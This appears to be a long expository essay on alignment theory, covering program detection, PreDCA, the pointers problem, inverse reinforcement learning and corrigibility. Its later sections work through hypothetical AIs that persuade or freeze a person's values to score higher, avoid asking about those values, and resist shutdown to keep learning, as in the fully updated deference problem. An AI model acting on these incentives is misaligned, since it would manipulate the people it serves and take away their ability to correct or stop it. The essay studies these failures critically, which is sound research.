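David Chalmers replied that matching a single history is not enough for a system to run a program. A program for the judge determines what she would have answered to other questions and in other moods. Putnam's definitions cover only the four states that the rock actually passed through. If the rock had been slightly warmer at the start, it would have passed through states that are neither "yes" nor "no", and nothing would have made it alternate between the two.

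Chalmers then found that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock that keeps ticking whatever happens, and a dial that stays wherever someone set it at the start. Every combination of dial setting and tick is a separate physical state. We can let each setting stand for one of the automaton's starting states, and each later tick at that setting for the state the automaton would have reached by then. All the statements about what would have happened are then true for any automaton without inputs. Chalmers's remedy is to require that each of the many separate values in a computer's state correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies. The rock fails this requirement because nothing in its clock and dial corresponds to the judge's memory acting on her temper.

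I find no way to state this requirement without also saying which divisions into parts are allowed, and a sceptic can press there.

It helps to penalize running time, as Leake and Persson's weights do. None of the judge's thinking happens in the rock, so a decoder that "reads" her answers from it has to compute them itself, which takes time. The maps that found an algorithm in networks with random weights succeeded in much the same way, by doing the computation themselves.

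### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel give a test that doesn't need a map from physical states to program states. Each of their hypotheses covers both the state of the physical world and the output of every program. An agent can be uncertain about the outputs because it hasn't run all the programs, so it can compare how the world would look if a program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If there is a difference, the world contains something that depends on the program.

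Suppose the program computes whether the judge says yes to some question. If its output is yes, a lamp in the courtroom lights up with probability 0.9, and if it is no, with probability 0.2. The two distributions overlap by $0.2+0.1=0.3$, the smaller probability of "lit" plus the smaller probability of "dark". The lamp can be independent of the program in at most that share of cases, so

$$P(\text{the program doesn't run})\le 1-d_{TV}=0.3,$$

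where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are. A rock on another continent behaves the same way whatever the output is, so it gives no reason to think that the program runs, however cleverly someone relabels its states.

The *bridge transform* extends this to all programs together. It takes a hypothesis about physics and program outputs, and adds a set containing every assignment of outputs that the physical facts don't rule out. If every assignment in the set gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. The transform can show that a program runs but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the rock might reveal some detail that depends on the program.

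If the agent assigned exact probabilities to program outputs, nearly every program would count as running. So it instead uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which are sets of probability distributions. The agent assigns no odds among the distributions in a set and plans for the worst one.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* objects that the test detects information about a program's output, whether or not the program runs. For example, one program might try to prove a formal system consistent while another tries to derive a contradiction from it. If either succeeds, the other can't. A universe that runs only one of them would still look different if the other's output were different, so the test counts both as running. By the same reasoning, a world that contains the judge also "runs" her opposite, a program that answers no whenever she would answer yes. That could be a serious problem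 for a rule that searches the running programs for someone whose goals it should adopt.

It is also unclear whether the test is objective. If a hypothesis includes a fact about a program, the transform counts that fact as present in the physical world, though it may only be the agent's belief. Kosoy and Appel suggest that once an agent has learned the fact, the fact is physically present in the agent, which is part of the world, but they leave this for further work.

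### Finding the user among the programs

Kosoy built an alignment proposal on the bridge transform, called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI finds the programs that are running and asks which of them are agents. A program $G$ counts as agent-like if it pursues some fairly simple goal unusually well. For a utility function $U$, define

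$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi}\big[U(\pi)\ge U(G)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a randomly chosen way of behaving. The program's score is the largest value of $g(G\mid U)-K(U)$ over all utility functions. If only one random policy in $2^{40}$ does as well as the judge at settling disputes, and this goal takes 25 bits to describe, she scores at least 15.

One reader worried that the best-scoring goal would be "behave exactly as this brain does". Suppose the brain takes a billion bits to describe and makes two billion yes-or-no choices. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, a random policy matches the brain with probability $2^{-2{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. This empty goal then gets two billion bits for skill, minus a billion for the brain's description, and scores a billion. But Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing random policies from a simplicity prior, which makes the probability of a match at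 least about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The goal then gets at most about a billion bits for skill, so its score is at most about 0.

The AI next looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented its code from running by behaving differently. If some of them are clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs, the hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by someone with aims of their own, and the AI discards it. Otherwise it works out which precursors are human and acts on a combination of their utility functions. These humans all existed before the AI did, so it gains nothing by changing what anyone wants afterwards.

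The definition of a precursor has a gap. If a hypothesis makes it certain that an engineer built the AI, then "the engineer didn't build it" contradicts the hypothesis, and the test gives no answer. Kosoy suggests applying the test to a less detailed version of the hypothesis, which leaves open whether the engineer built the AI.

The AI's precursors include people as remote as an engineer's great-grandmother, so the AI still has to identify the right human. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) suggests starting the AI in a room with the user, who can read everything it prints and whom it can watch through a camera. At that stage, no other agent has such a short and tight causal loop with the AI. This setup is part of a revised scheme, Physicalist Superimitation, in which the AI pursues the user's goals more effectively than the user could. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no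 user or more than one. In each remaining hypothesis, it infers the user's utility function, and it then chooses the policy with the highest expected value across all of them.

The revised scheme also addresses where a person's inputs and outputs begin. The inputs might be light on the retina and the outputs muscle movements, or both might be voltages at the edge of the brain. A system wired to sensors on someone's muscles might refer to the sensors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that searching for agents among the running programs may settle the boundary, but states that it is unclear where the boundary would fall for humans.

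This approach depends heavily on people having something close to a utility function. Kosoy argues that when we ask which AI would be good for us, we already treat ourselves as having values and choosing according to them. That is a reason to start with the simple model, but it doesn't show that the search would return values we would recognise as ours, especially since several utility functions may fit a person's behaviour about equally well.

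*A short critique* questions whether the classification can exclude simulators. The AI must search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and a simulator's world can contain precursors as similar to humans as the test requires. Kosoy has since conjectured that filtering may be unnecessary. If the AI and the user share a world, have access to each other's observations and start from compatible beliefs, they should come to accept the same hypotheses. The AI would then accept a simulation hypothesis only if the user had equally good reason to. The conjecture concerns an AI whose learning method provably converges on the truth. Critics have pointed out that a practical system uses shortcuts in its search that could introduce other aims.

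The original framework also forced an agent to prefer worlds that run more programs, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It implies that no world can be worse than an empty one, and that death is always the worst outcome for a selfish agent. This is a problem because people can easily imagine fates worse than death. A later modification removes the principle, roughly by assuming that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

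Some people doubt that anyone can specify a human this way. In an exchange about *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, one person challenged another to write down a formula for their favourite human. The other replied that language models already contain much more compact pointers, in ordinary words, but the first answered that further training with rewards tends to make the meanings of those words drift. The challenge is a fair objection to Christiano's definition, which needs a model of the person, but less so to QACI and PreDCA, which specify a person by their relation to a file or to the AI, though their formulas for those relations are far from finished.

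Kosoy now calls the framework formal computational realism and the alignment scheme Computational Superimitation. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. An appeal for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. The team works mainly on the general theory of learning agents, and the superimitation scheme is one candidate application. Kosoy hopes eventually to see a superintelligent system built on some version of the scheme, but only after the theory is much more developed and people have tested smaller models.

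### Choosing between exact duplicates

If a distant planet duplicates ours exactly, QACI finds the question file on both. As long as the planets stay alike, the two judges would give the same answer to any hypothetical question, so it doesn't matter how the AI divides the weight between them.

Duplicates matter if they start to behave differently, as they would if a simulator copied the courthouse and replaced the judge once the question arrived. As with the universal prior, enough simulated copies would outweigh the original. Choosing the earliest copy wouldn't help if each simulation has its own clock, since the question then arrives at the same clock time in all of them.

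In infra-Bayesian physicalism, having more copies gives a program no advantage, because the number of times a universe runs a program isn't well defined. *A short critique* counts this against the framework, since most people think it matters how many copies of someone are suffering. But it is convenient for finding the judge's values, because the rule returns her program, which is the same on both planets.

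Designers who want to protect the woman herself need to identify her by her relation to the AI. If the distant planet has no AI, only one judge is in a causal loop with the AI, and the rule can pick her out. If the other courthouse has an identical AI, each judge is in a loop with the AI in her own building. Both AIs run the same program, so they act the same way when they observe the same things. When one sends a guard to the room next door, so does the other, and each guard reaches the right judge, even though no description in the program applies to only one of the women.

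Now suppose there is a bomb under our courthouse and none under the other, and neither AI can detect it. Both AIs must act the same way, so the program has to weigh an evacuation that saves one judge against the trouble it causes the other. In the loss functions that Kosoy and Appel originally proposed, the best-off copy determines the result. A program that protected the judge by that standard would have no reason to evacuate, because the judge on the other planet is safe. Without the monotonicity principle, designers could count the death of either judge as a loss, but they would have to write that into the goal themselves.

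## Human values as the thing pointed to

Designers who write the judge's safety into an AI's goal have chosen one thing on her behalf. Usually they would rather the AI act on whatever matters to her. Even if the search has found the right woman and the AI has a record of everything she does, the AI still has to work out what she values and what those values are about.

### Values whose inputs nobody observes

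In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth treats a person as a perfect reasoner, to show that the difficulty would remain even if people made no mistakes. If the judge is such a reasoner, she has a causal model $M$ of the world, with variables $X$ for litigants, trees and relatives. Most of these are latent, since she infers them from light and sound. She chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb E_M\big[u(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(A=a)\big],$$

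where $u$ is her utility function. The function takes the real values of $X$ as its input, but her choices depend only on her estimate of the result. If a cousin of hers went missing ten years ago, she hopes that he is alive and happy. A comforting lie wouldn't give her what she hopes for, and she may never find out whether she got it.

Now suppose an AI shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a massacre in a remote country. She ranks such a world low if its pictures include a news photograph of mass graves, but otherwise she doesn't notice the massacre. The AI may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. It has learned what raises her estimate of $u$ rather than what raises $u$. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead would help only if she could foresee their effects and her model were accurate. Her model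 would also have to be able to represent the actions. A premodern farmer, for example, could hardly have ranked plans that involve genetic engineering.

Her choices also don't show how much she values things they don't affect. If $u$ is a sum $\sum_i f_i(X_i)$ and a decision changes only $X_3$, she only needs to compare values of $f_3$, so she never works out how good the whole world is. The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai can therefore matter to her without affecting anything she does.

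An AI trying to increase $u$ has to evaluate it in some model. If it uses her model, it will predict the world as badly as she does. If it uses its own, that model may not contain the inputs to $u$, just as the vault's predictor might contain nothing that matches "diamond". Wentworth's problem is to specify which functions of which variables in the AI's model or in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and what "correspond" means.

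Demski, whom Wentworth credits with earlier work on the subject, separates several difficulties that people tend to conflate. First, the judge can consider only small parts of the world, so someone has to say what it would mean to apply her values more fully than she can. Second, the AI needs a compact goal such as "help her", from which it can learn the details, but such a goal may reward it for tampering with her. Third, her behaviour may fit many different values. Fourth, her concepts may be missing from the AI's model, which is Wentworth's main concern. These difficulties matter because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of an approximate target to diverge from the real one once something optimises it hard.

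### Caring about ghosts

Wentworth mentions a person who wants ghosts to be happy. This seems harmless, since nobody has to look after ghosts that don't exist. Demski therefore gives a harder case, in which the judge has built her whole morality on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors. They are her reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives. If she already has a settled view about what to do in a world without ghosts, the AI can learn that view. But if she learned that there are no ghosts, she might no longer know what to believe, and might not trust her own first reaction. Then the AI can't just predict that reaction and treat it as what she really values.

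One reader objected that people's motives don't work this way. If only a few of the judge's motives involve ghosts, the others will remain, and she will go on protecting her family. Another pointed out that someone who burns incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because she likes the smell, and that some of these other motives may be worth serving. Both remarks make the extreme case less likely, but the second also shows how little we can infer from her behaviour about which motive she acted on.

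A concept can also be imprecise and still refer to something. Some psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, rather than a single hidden condition that causes them. An AI that models the symptoms separately may have no variable for depression, even though depression is something people want to get rid of. Wentworth's framing suggests finding the best translation between people's model and the AI's. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the AI should then notice this rather than settle for the best available one.

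Demski proposes that the judge use her own model to test whether an AI's estimates correlate with depression as she conceives it. She can believe that they do even if the AI's model looks nothing like hers, just as she might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for work on depression to recognise it better than she can. The test doesn't use correlation with her own guesses about who is depressed, because the AI could improve that by fooling her. This seems the right kind of test, though it relies on her being a good judge of experts.

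Kosoy's review of the post compares the problem to an "ontological crisis", in which an agent's goals are defined in terms of a picture of what exists, and that picture then changes. Kosoy thinks the main thing missing from Wentworth's account is that people learn. The judge has a range of hypotheses rather than one fixed model, and her utility has to apply to all of them. Kosoy's solution gives her a loose basic picture of the world, with states $S_{\text{ont}}$ and a reward $r$ for each. Every detailed hypothesis, with states $S$, comes with a map $\iota:S\to S_{\text{ont}}$ that is consistent with how the basic picture changes over time. The reward of a detailed state $s$ is then $r(\iota(s))$.

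Suppose her basic picture has two states, "ancestors content" and "ancestors angry", and the only rule is that offerings tend to make them content. A hypothesis without ghosts might still fit, if $\iota$ maps every day after an offering to "ancestors content". The AI would then burn incense on her behalf. Avoiding this would require adding a "no ancestors" state with its own reward to the basic picture, which again raises Demski's question of what she would want in that case.

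Kosoy adds that the AI should adopt the judge's prior as well as her utility, so that running it is reasonable from her point of view. This makes it puzzling how the AI could do better than she does. Kosoy answers that it has different senses and tools, including a computer it can program, which lets it consider hypotheses that she can't.

### One record of behaviour, many sets of values

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with a branch of economics that does much the same thing, and finds that in both fields many reward functions can explain the same choices. The methods are still useful. Economists inferred the preferences of Danish car buyers and used them to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Researchers inferred route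 preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

These methods assume that people pursue their goals fairly well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. It represents all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ perfectly fits a person with policy $\pi$ whenever $p(R)=\pi$.

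For any planner $p$, define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

So if one pair fits, the pair with both signs reversed fits too. Other pairs fit just as easily.

| Planner | Reward | Resulting account of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, mostly rational | $R$ | She wants fair hearings and usually brings them about |
| $-p$, mostly anti-rational | $-R$ | She wants unfair hearings and usually defeats her own purpose |
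| Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 | She wants nothing and simply behaves this way |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, otherwise 0 | She wants only to do exactly what she does |

A simplicity prior doesn't remove the silly accounts. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe her policy, and 50,000 more to separate her aims from her biases in a way most people would accept. Describing the planner that ignores its reward takes only the million bits for the policy and perhaps 100 bits of instructions, so that account gets $2^{49{,}900}$ times the weight of the sensible one. Reversing both signs in the sensible account adds perhaps ten bits, so the prior barely distinguishes a woman who wants fair hearings from one who wants the opposite.

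Those bit counts are only illustrative. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair, and the reversed pair is about as long as the original. They give reasons to expect the sensible account to be longer, but don't prove it. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and more so for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. The reversed pair is a serious enough problem by itself, even if that conjecture is false.

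Every reward function fits the judge's behaviour when paired with some planner, so no policy is safe for the AI. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Watching the judge in more situations wouldn't help, because the AI already knows exactly what she would do in each.

One critic replies that nothing in a person resembles a reversed planner. If part of the judge steers her towards ice cream, that part is a liking for ice cream, and it makes no sense to call it a hatred of ice cream that always fails. This is plausible about brains, but it relies on an extra assumption about what counts as wanting something, which doesn't follow from her behaviour, the only evidence the learner has in the theorem.

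### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative. People often agree about what someone else wants and where she is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions. The most common one in machine learning is that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the value of the action to her and $\beta$ is a positive number. With $\beta=1$, an option she picks 73 per cent of the time is worth about 1 more to her than the alternative. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the reversed planner. However, a learner that assumes this treats regular mistakes as preferences. If the judge refuses requests late in the day because she is tired, the learner infers that she likes refusing them at that hour.

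*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes less. Several people demonstrate a task imperfectly, and someone sets in advance how far each may fall short of the best performance. Each person's demonstrations rule out some reward functions, and the learner keeps the rest. We can treat the judge in the morning and the judge in the evening as two demonstrators. Let $d$ be how much better it is, by her values, to grant a certain request than to refuse it. She grants it in the morning, when we assume her choice loses at most 0.1, so $d$ is at least $-0.1$. She refuses it in the evening, when we allow a loss of up to 0.5, so $d$ is at most 0.5. If $d$ is actually 0.4, this range excludes the reversed value of $-0.4$ but not 0, so she might still have no preference. The limits on her loss also have to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

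Even when the planner is known, some ambiguity remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much for the standard planners. They find that the ambiguity is harmless if the AI uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that the reward can fail in a new one. Suppose half the cases that the judge sends to mediation end in a settlement. She might assign 2 to a settlement and 0 to a failure, or 1 to mediation however it ends. Either way, mediation is worth 1 on average, and she prefers it to a hearing worth 0.6. In a court where only a tenth of mediations succeed, mediation is worth 0.2 under the first reward and she should choose the hearing, but under the second she should still choose mediation.

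Skalse and Abate also find that small errors about how a person discounts the future can badly distort the inferred reward. If the judge is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one 500 steps later, a learner that assumes she discounts by 1 per cent a step infers that the later reward is about 150, while one that assumes 2 per cent infers about 24,000. Most methods assume a constant discount rate, although psychologists have found that people's rates fall as the delay grows.

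Researchers have responded partly by setting a weaker goal. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour in a game as the player's own, instead of trying to recover the player's exact reward. Data from a single fixed pair of policies can be too little even for that. A reward that preserves behaviour is enough for an AI that only has to play the same game, but it wouldn't be enough for an AI that gives the judge options she has never had before.

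### What different learners might have in common

None of these assumptions ensures that the AI has a variable for what the judge cares about. The hope is that different learners in the same world end up with the same latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this must happen. Two learners, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them by different latent variables. Each learner's latent must *mediate* between the observations, meaning that they are independent once we know it. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it is also redundant, so that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

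$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas comes close to this. A thermometer in either half of a container gives the temperature of both, and once we know the temperature, the exact motions of molecules in one half give us almost no information about those in the other.

The theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The two observations are connected only through Bob's latent, so if each of them reveals $\Lambda$, that information must have come through his latent, which therefore determines $\Lambda$ too. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once we know $X_1$, learning $X_2$ can't tell us anything more about $X_1$. He could equally use $X_2$, so Alice can be sure only if her latent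 is a function of each.

Exact natural latents are rare, but the result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and toss it in two batches of 1,000. Someone who has seen the second batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

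Suppose the judge's answers on Monday and Tuesday are connected only by how strict she generally is, and she answers enough questions each day to show it. Then any learner that explains the connection must represent her strictness in some form. Her mood on Monday doesn't affect her answers on Tuesday, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another learner will represent it. Nor does it guarantee that another learner will represent the fate of the missing cousin, which may leave no evidence anywhere. The theorem therefore guarantees least about the values that made the pointers problem hard. It also applies only if the learners agree on the probabilities of the two observations, so it doesn't cover an AI that predicts them better than the judge does.

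Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that concepts often converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find human concepts inside neural networks. But learners can organise the same data differently, as when some of the orbit networks learned ellipses and others learned forces. The theorem allows this because it guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but not that the information is easy to find there. Two natural latents over the same observations can also differ by any reversible relabelling, much like the sources in nonlinear independent component analysis.

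Suppose convergence succeeds so well that the AI has every latent variable the judge has. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two would still have to work out which words stand for which latents. The AI would also have to learn which of these variables she values and in which direction, because the reversed account of her uses the same ones. The variables could include both "litigants get a fair hearing" and "litigants think they got a fair hearing". And if she loves her nephew, the AI can't tell from a shared concept of a person that she means him and not his twin.

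### Values that contain "us"

Even a correctly learned value can change when another agent adopts it. *De Dicto and De Se Reference Matters for Alignment* begins with a man called Jamal who says he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. On the *de re* reading (about the thing), he loves a particular woman and believes the description fits her. On the *de dicto* reading (about what is said), he would marry whoever fits the description. A *de se* reading is about oneself, as in "I want to be safe".

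The essay applies this distinction to an AI that observes that humans care about human suffering. On a de re reading, the AI comes to care about humans. On a de dicto reading, it cares about whatever has the qualities that make humans worth caring about, and AIs may one day have more of these than people do. On a de se reading, people care about their own kind, so an AI that copies the value cares about AIs. The essay argues that the de se reading is the most likely, because evolution would favour it and it would be an odd coincidence if people just happened to pick out their own species.

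In a discussion of the linked post *On my AI Fable*, a reader replies that this is not an actual problem for inverse reinforcement learning. That seems right for the standard method. If the state of the world includes whether the judge has eaten, a learned reward that goes up when she eats will do so no matter who is maximising it. The worry is more serious for a system that imitates how people think, since it might copy the word "us" without copying who the word referred to.

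The instruction "do what the judge values" has the same two readings. Read de re, it refers to the things she in fact cares about, such as fair hearings and her nephew. Read de dicto, it refers to whatever comes to fit the description "what the judge values", and the AI may be able to influence what fits.

### Values that change

Suppose the judge values accurate rulings, and with the AI's help the court can satisfy her to a degree of 0.7. The AI could instead persuade her that only speed matters, then make the court as fast as possible by sacrificing accuracy. The invented numbers below show when the AI would do better by persuading her.

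| The AI maximises | Leave her as she is | Persuade her that only speed matters |
|---|---|---|
| What she values now | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Whatever she values at the time | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| What she would value if she reflected, starting as she is today | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| What she would value if she reflected, starting as she is when the AI asks | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the AI's target changes whenever a person's values change, the AI gains by changing her values. Defining the target as what she would value after reflection helps only if the reflection starts from a fixed version of her, not one the AI has already changed. Christiano's definition fixes the starting point by using a past record to determine who does the reflecting.

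Fixing the target to what she values now makes it a rigid pointer and removes the AI's reward for persuading her. But the AI may then gain by preventing her from changing. Suppose experience would make her more merciful next year, and her instructions would then be worth only 0.5 by today's standard. The AI gains 0.2 by keeping her away from that experience or ignoring her afterwards. Fixing the target to what she would value on reflection is better in this respect, because the AI might find that she would approve of becoming more merciful. But the AI has to work out correctly what she would value on reflection, because nobody can change the target later if it gets this wrong.

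Demski considers an AI that always serves the judge as she currently is, switching to the new version of her whenever she changes. The AI's goals are then no less consistent over time than her own. At any given time, the AI has no reason to make her easier to please, but it may still have reason to stop her from changing, because by her current standards it would later be serving the wrong version of her.

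Another proposal is for the AI to plan as if its actions couldn't influence the judge's values. Demski attributes the idea to Stuart Armstrong and notes that it can lead to strange plans. If the judge and the clerk hear the same speech and are equally easy to persuade, the AI would plan for the clerk to change his mind and the judge to keep hers. If the judge would adopt any values the AI suggested, the AI would hold fixed a mixture of all the values it might have suggested.

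### Agents that would rather not ask

An AI can also influence what it learns about her values without changing her. It can ask its questions when she is tired, phrase them to get a certain answer, or choose not to ask. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that considers it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which view is correct.

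If the agent judges its future actions by its present mixture of values, it won't ask which values are correct. Half the time the answer would lead it to bake one cake, which the mixture values at 0.5, and half the time to cause three deaths, valued at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it gets by causing three deaths without asking. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values that turn out to be correct in that case. Asking is then worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, so the agent asks.

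This remedy fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values officially remain an even mixture, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. Evidence about ordinary facts doesn't create this loophole, because someone who knows what she will come to believe should believe it already. Armstrong requires the same of values, and calls the rule "conservation of expected ethics". If $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, then for every action $a$ and every fact $h$,

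$$\mathbb E\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h).$$

The rule has to include the fact $h$. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, but expects to hear that the harder one is right. Its overall odds stay even, so it would satisfy a rule without $h$. But hearing this would still reduce its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would avoid finding out.

Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that obeys the rule, and suspects the rule may be too strong. An alternative is to compensate the agent whenever it switches from utility $u$ to utility $v$, by giving it a constant equal to what it expected under $u$ minus what it expects under $v$. If it expected 10 before and expects 4 after, it gets 6. It then gains nothing by blocking or causing the change. Armstrong's proof also shows that the agent is indifferent to which new utility it receives. Such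 an agent has no motive to manipulate the judge's answers, but it also has no motive to avoid distorting them by accident. It might also neglect the equipment that lets people change its values, or build other agents that lack this equipment.

### Deferring until there is nothing left to learn

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues have proposed assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. This uncertainty should make the AI cautious. If the judge reaches for the off switch, she probably knows something about her preferences that the AI doesn't, so the AI should let her press it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this idea between Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation.

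The institute's objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be correct. If it acts on its present guess, it expects to score 0.4 on the correct one. If it lets people shut it down and manage without it, it expects them to score 0.6. With only these two options, it should accept the shutdown. But it could also stay on, watch what people do until it knows which function is correct, and then act, which might score 0.9. The AI therefore has a reason to resist being switched off now, because it could learn more by staying on.

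Making people's behaviour uninformative doesn't help. If their actions revealed nothing about the correct function, the AI would have no reason to expect them to score well on that function after the shutdown. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI eventually maximises the average of the remaining functions and behaves as though it had a single fixed goal.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI that has learned the judge's preferences correctly is right to stay on, because shutting it down would be a mistake by her own standards. In their view, the real danger is that the AI never considered the true utility function, a problem that would affect almost any approach. The critics can accept this, but they wanted the off switch as a safeguard against that kind of error in the AI. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that plans to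 fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, but not about whether to make the paperclips.

A participant in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, an online discussion, agrees that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the problem of deference very compelling and rejects the approach for other reasons. Others think the critics ask for the impossible, since no rational agent could let people correct it forever without ever concluding that the people, rather than the agent, were confused. Some hope that full updating is a long way off, and that research on human preferences can meanwhile supply priors good enough for the systems in use. Uncertainty would then be a useful stopgap, although an AI that can foresee its later confidence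 may act on it early.

The planner the AI attributes to the judge also affects how much it can learn from her orders. Suppose she tells it to stop. If it assumes she mostly pursues what she values, the order is evidence that stopping is good by her values. On the account with both signs reversed, the same order is evidence that carrying on is good. The order is equally likely on both accounts, so hearing it doesn't change the odds between them.
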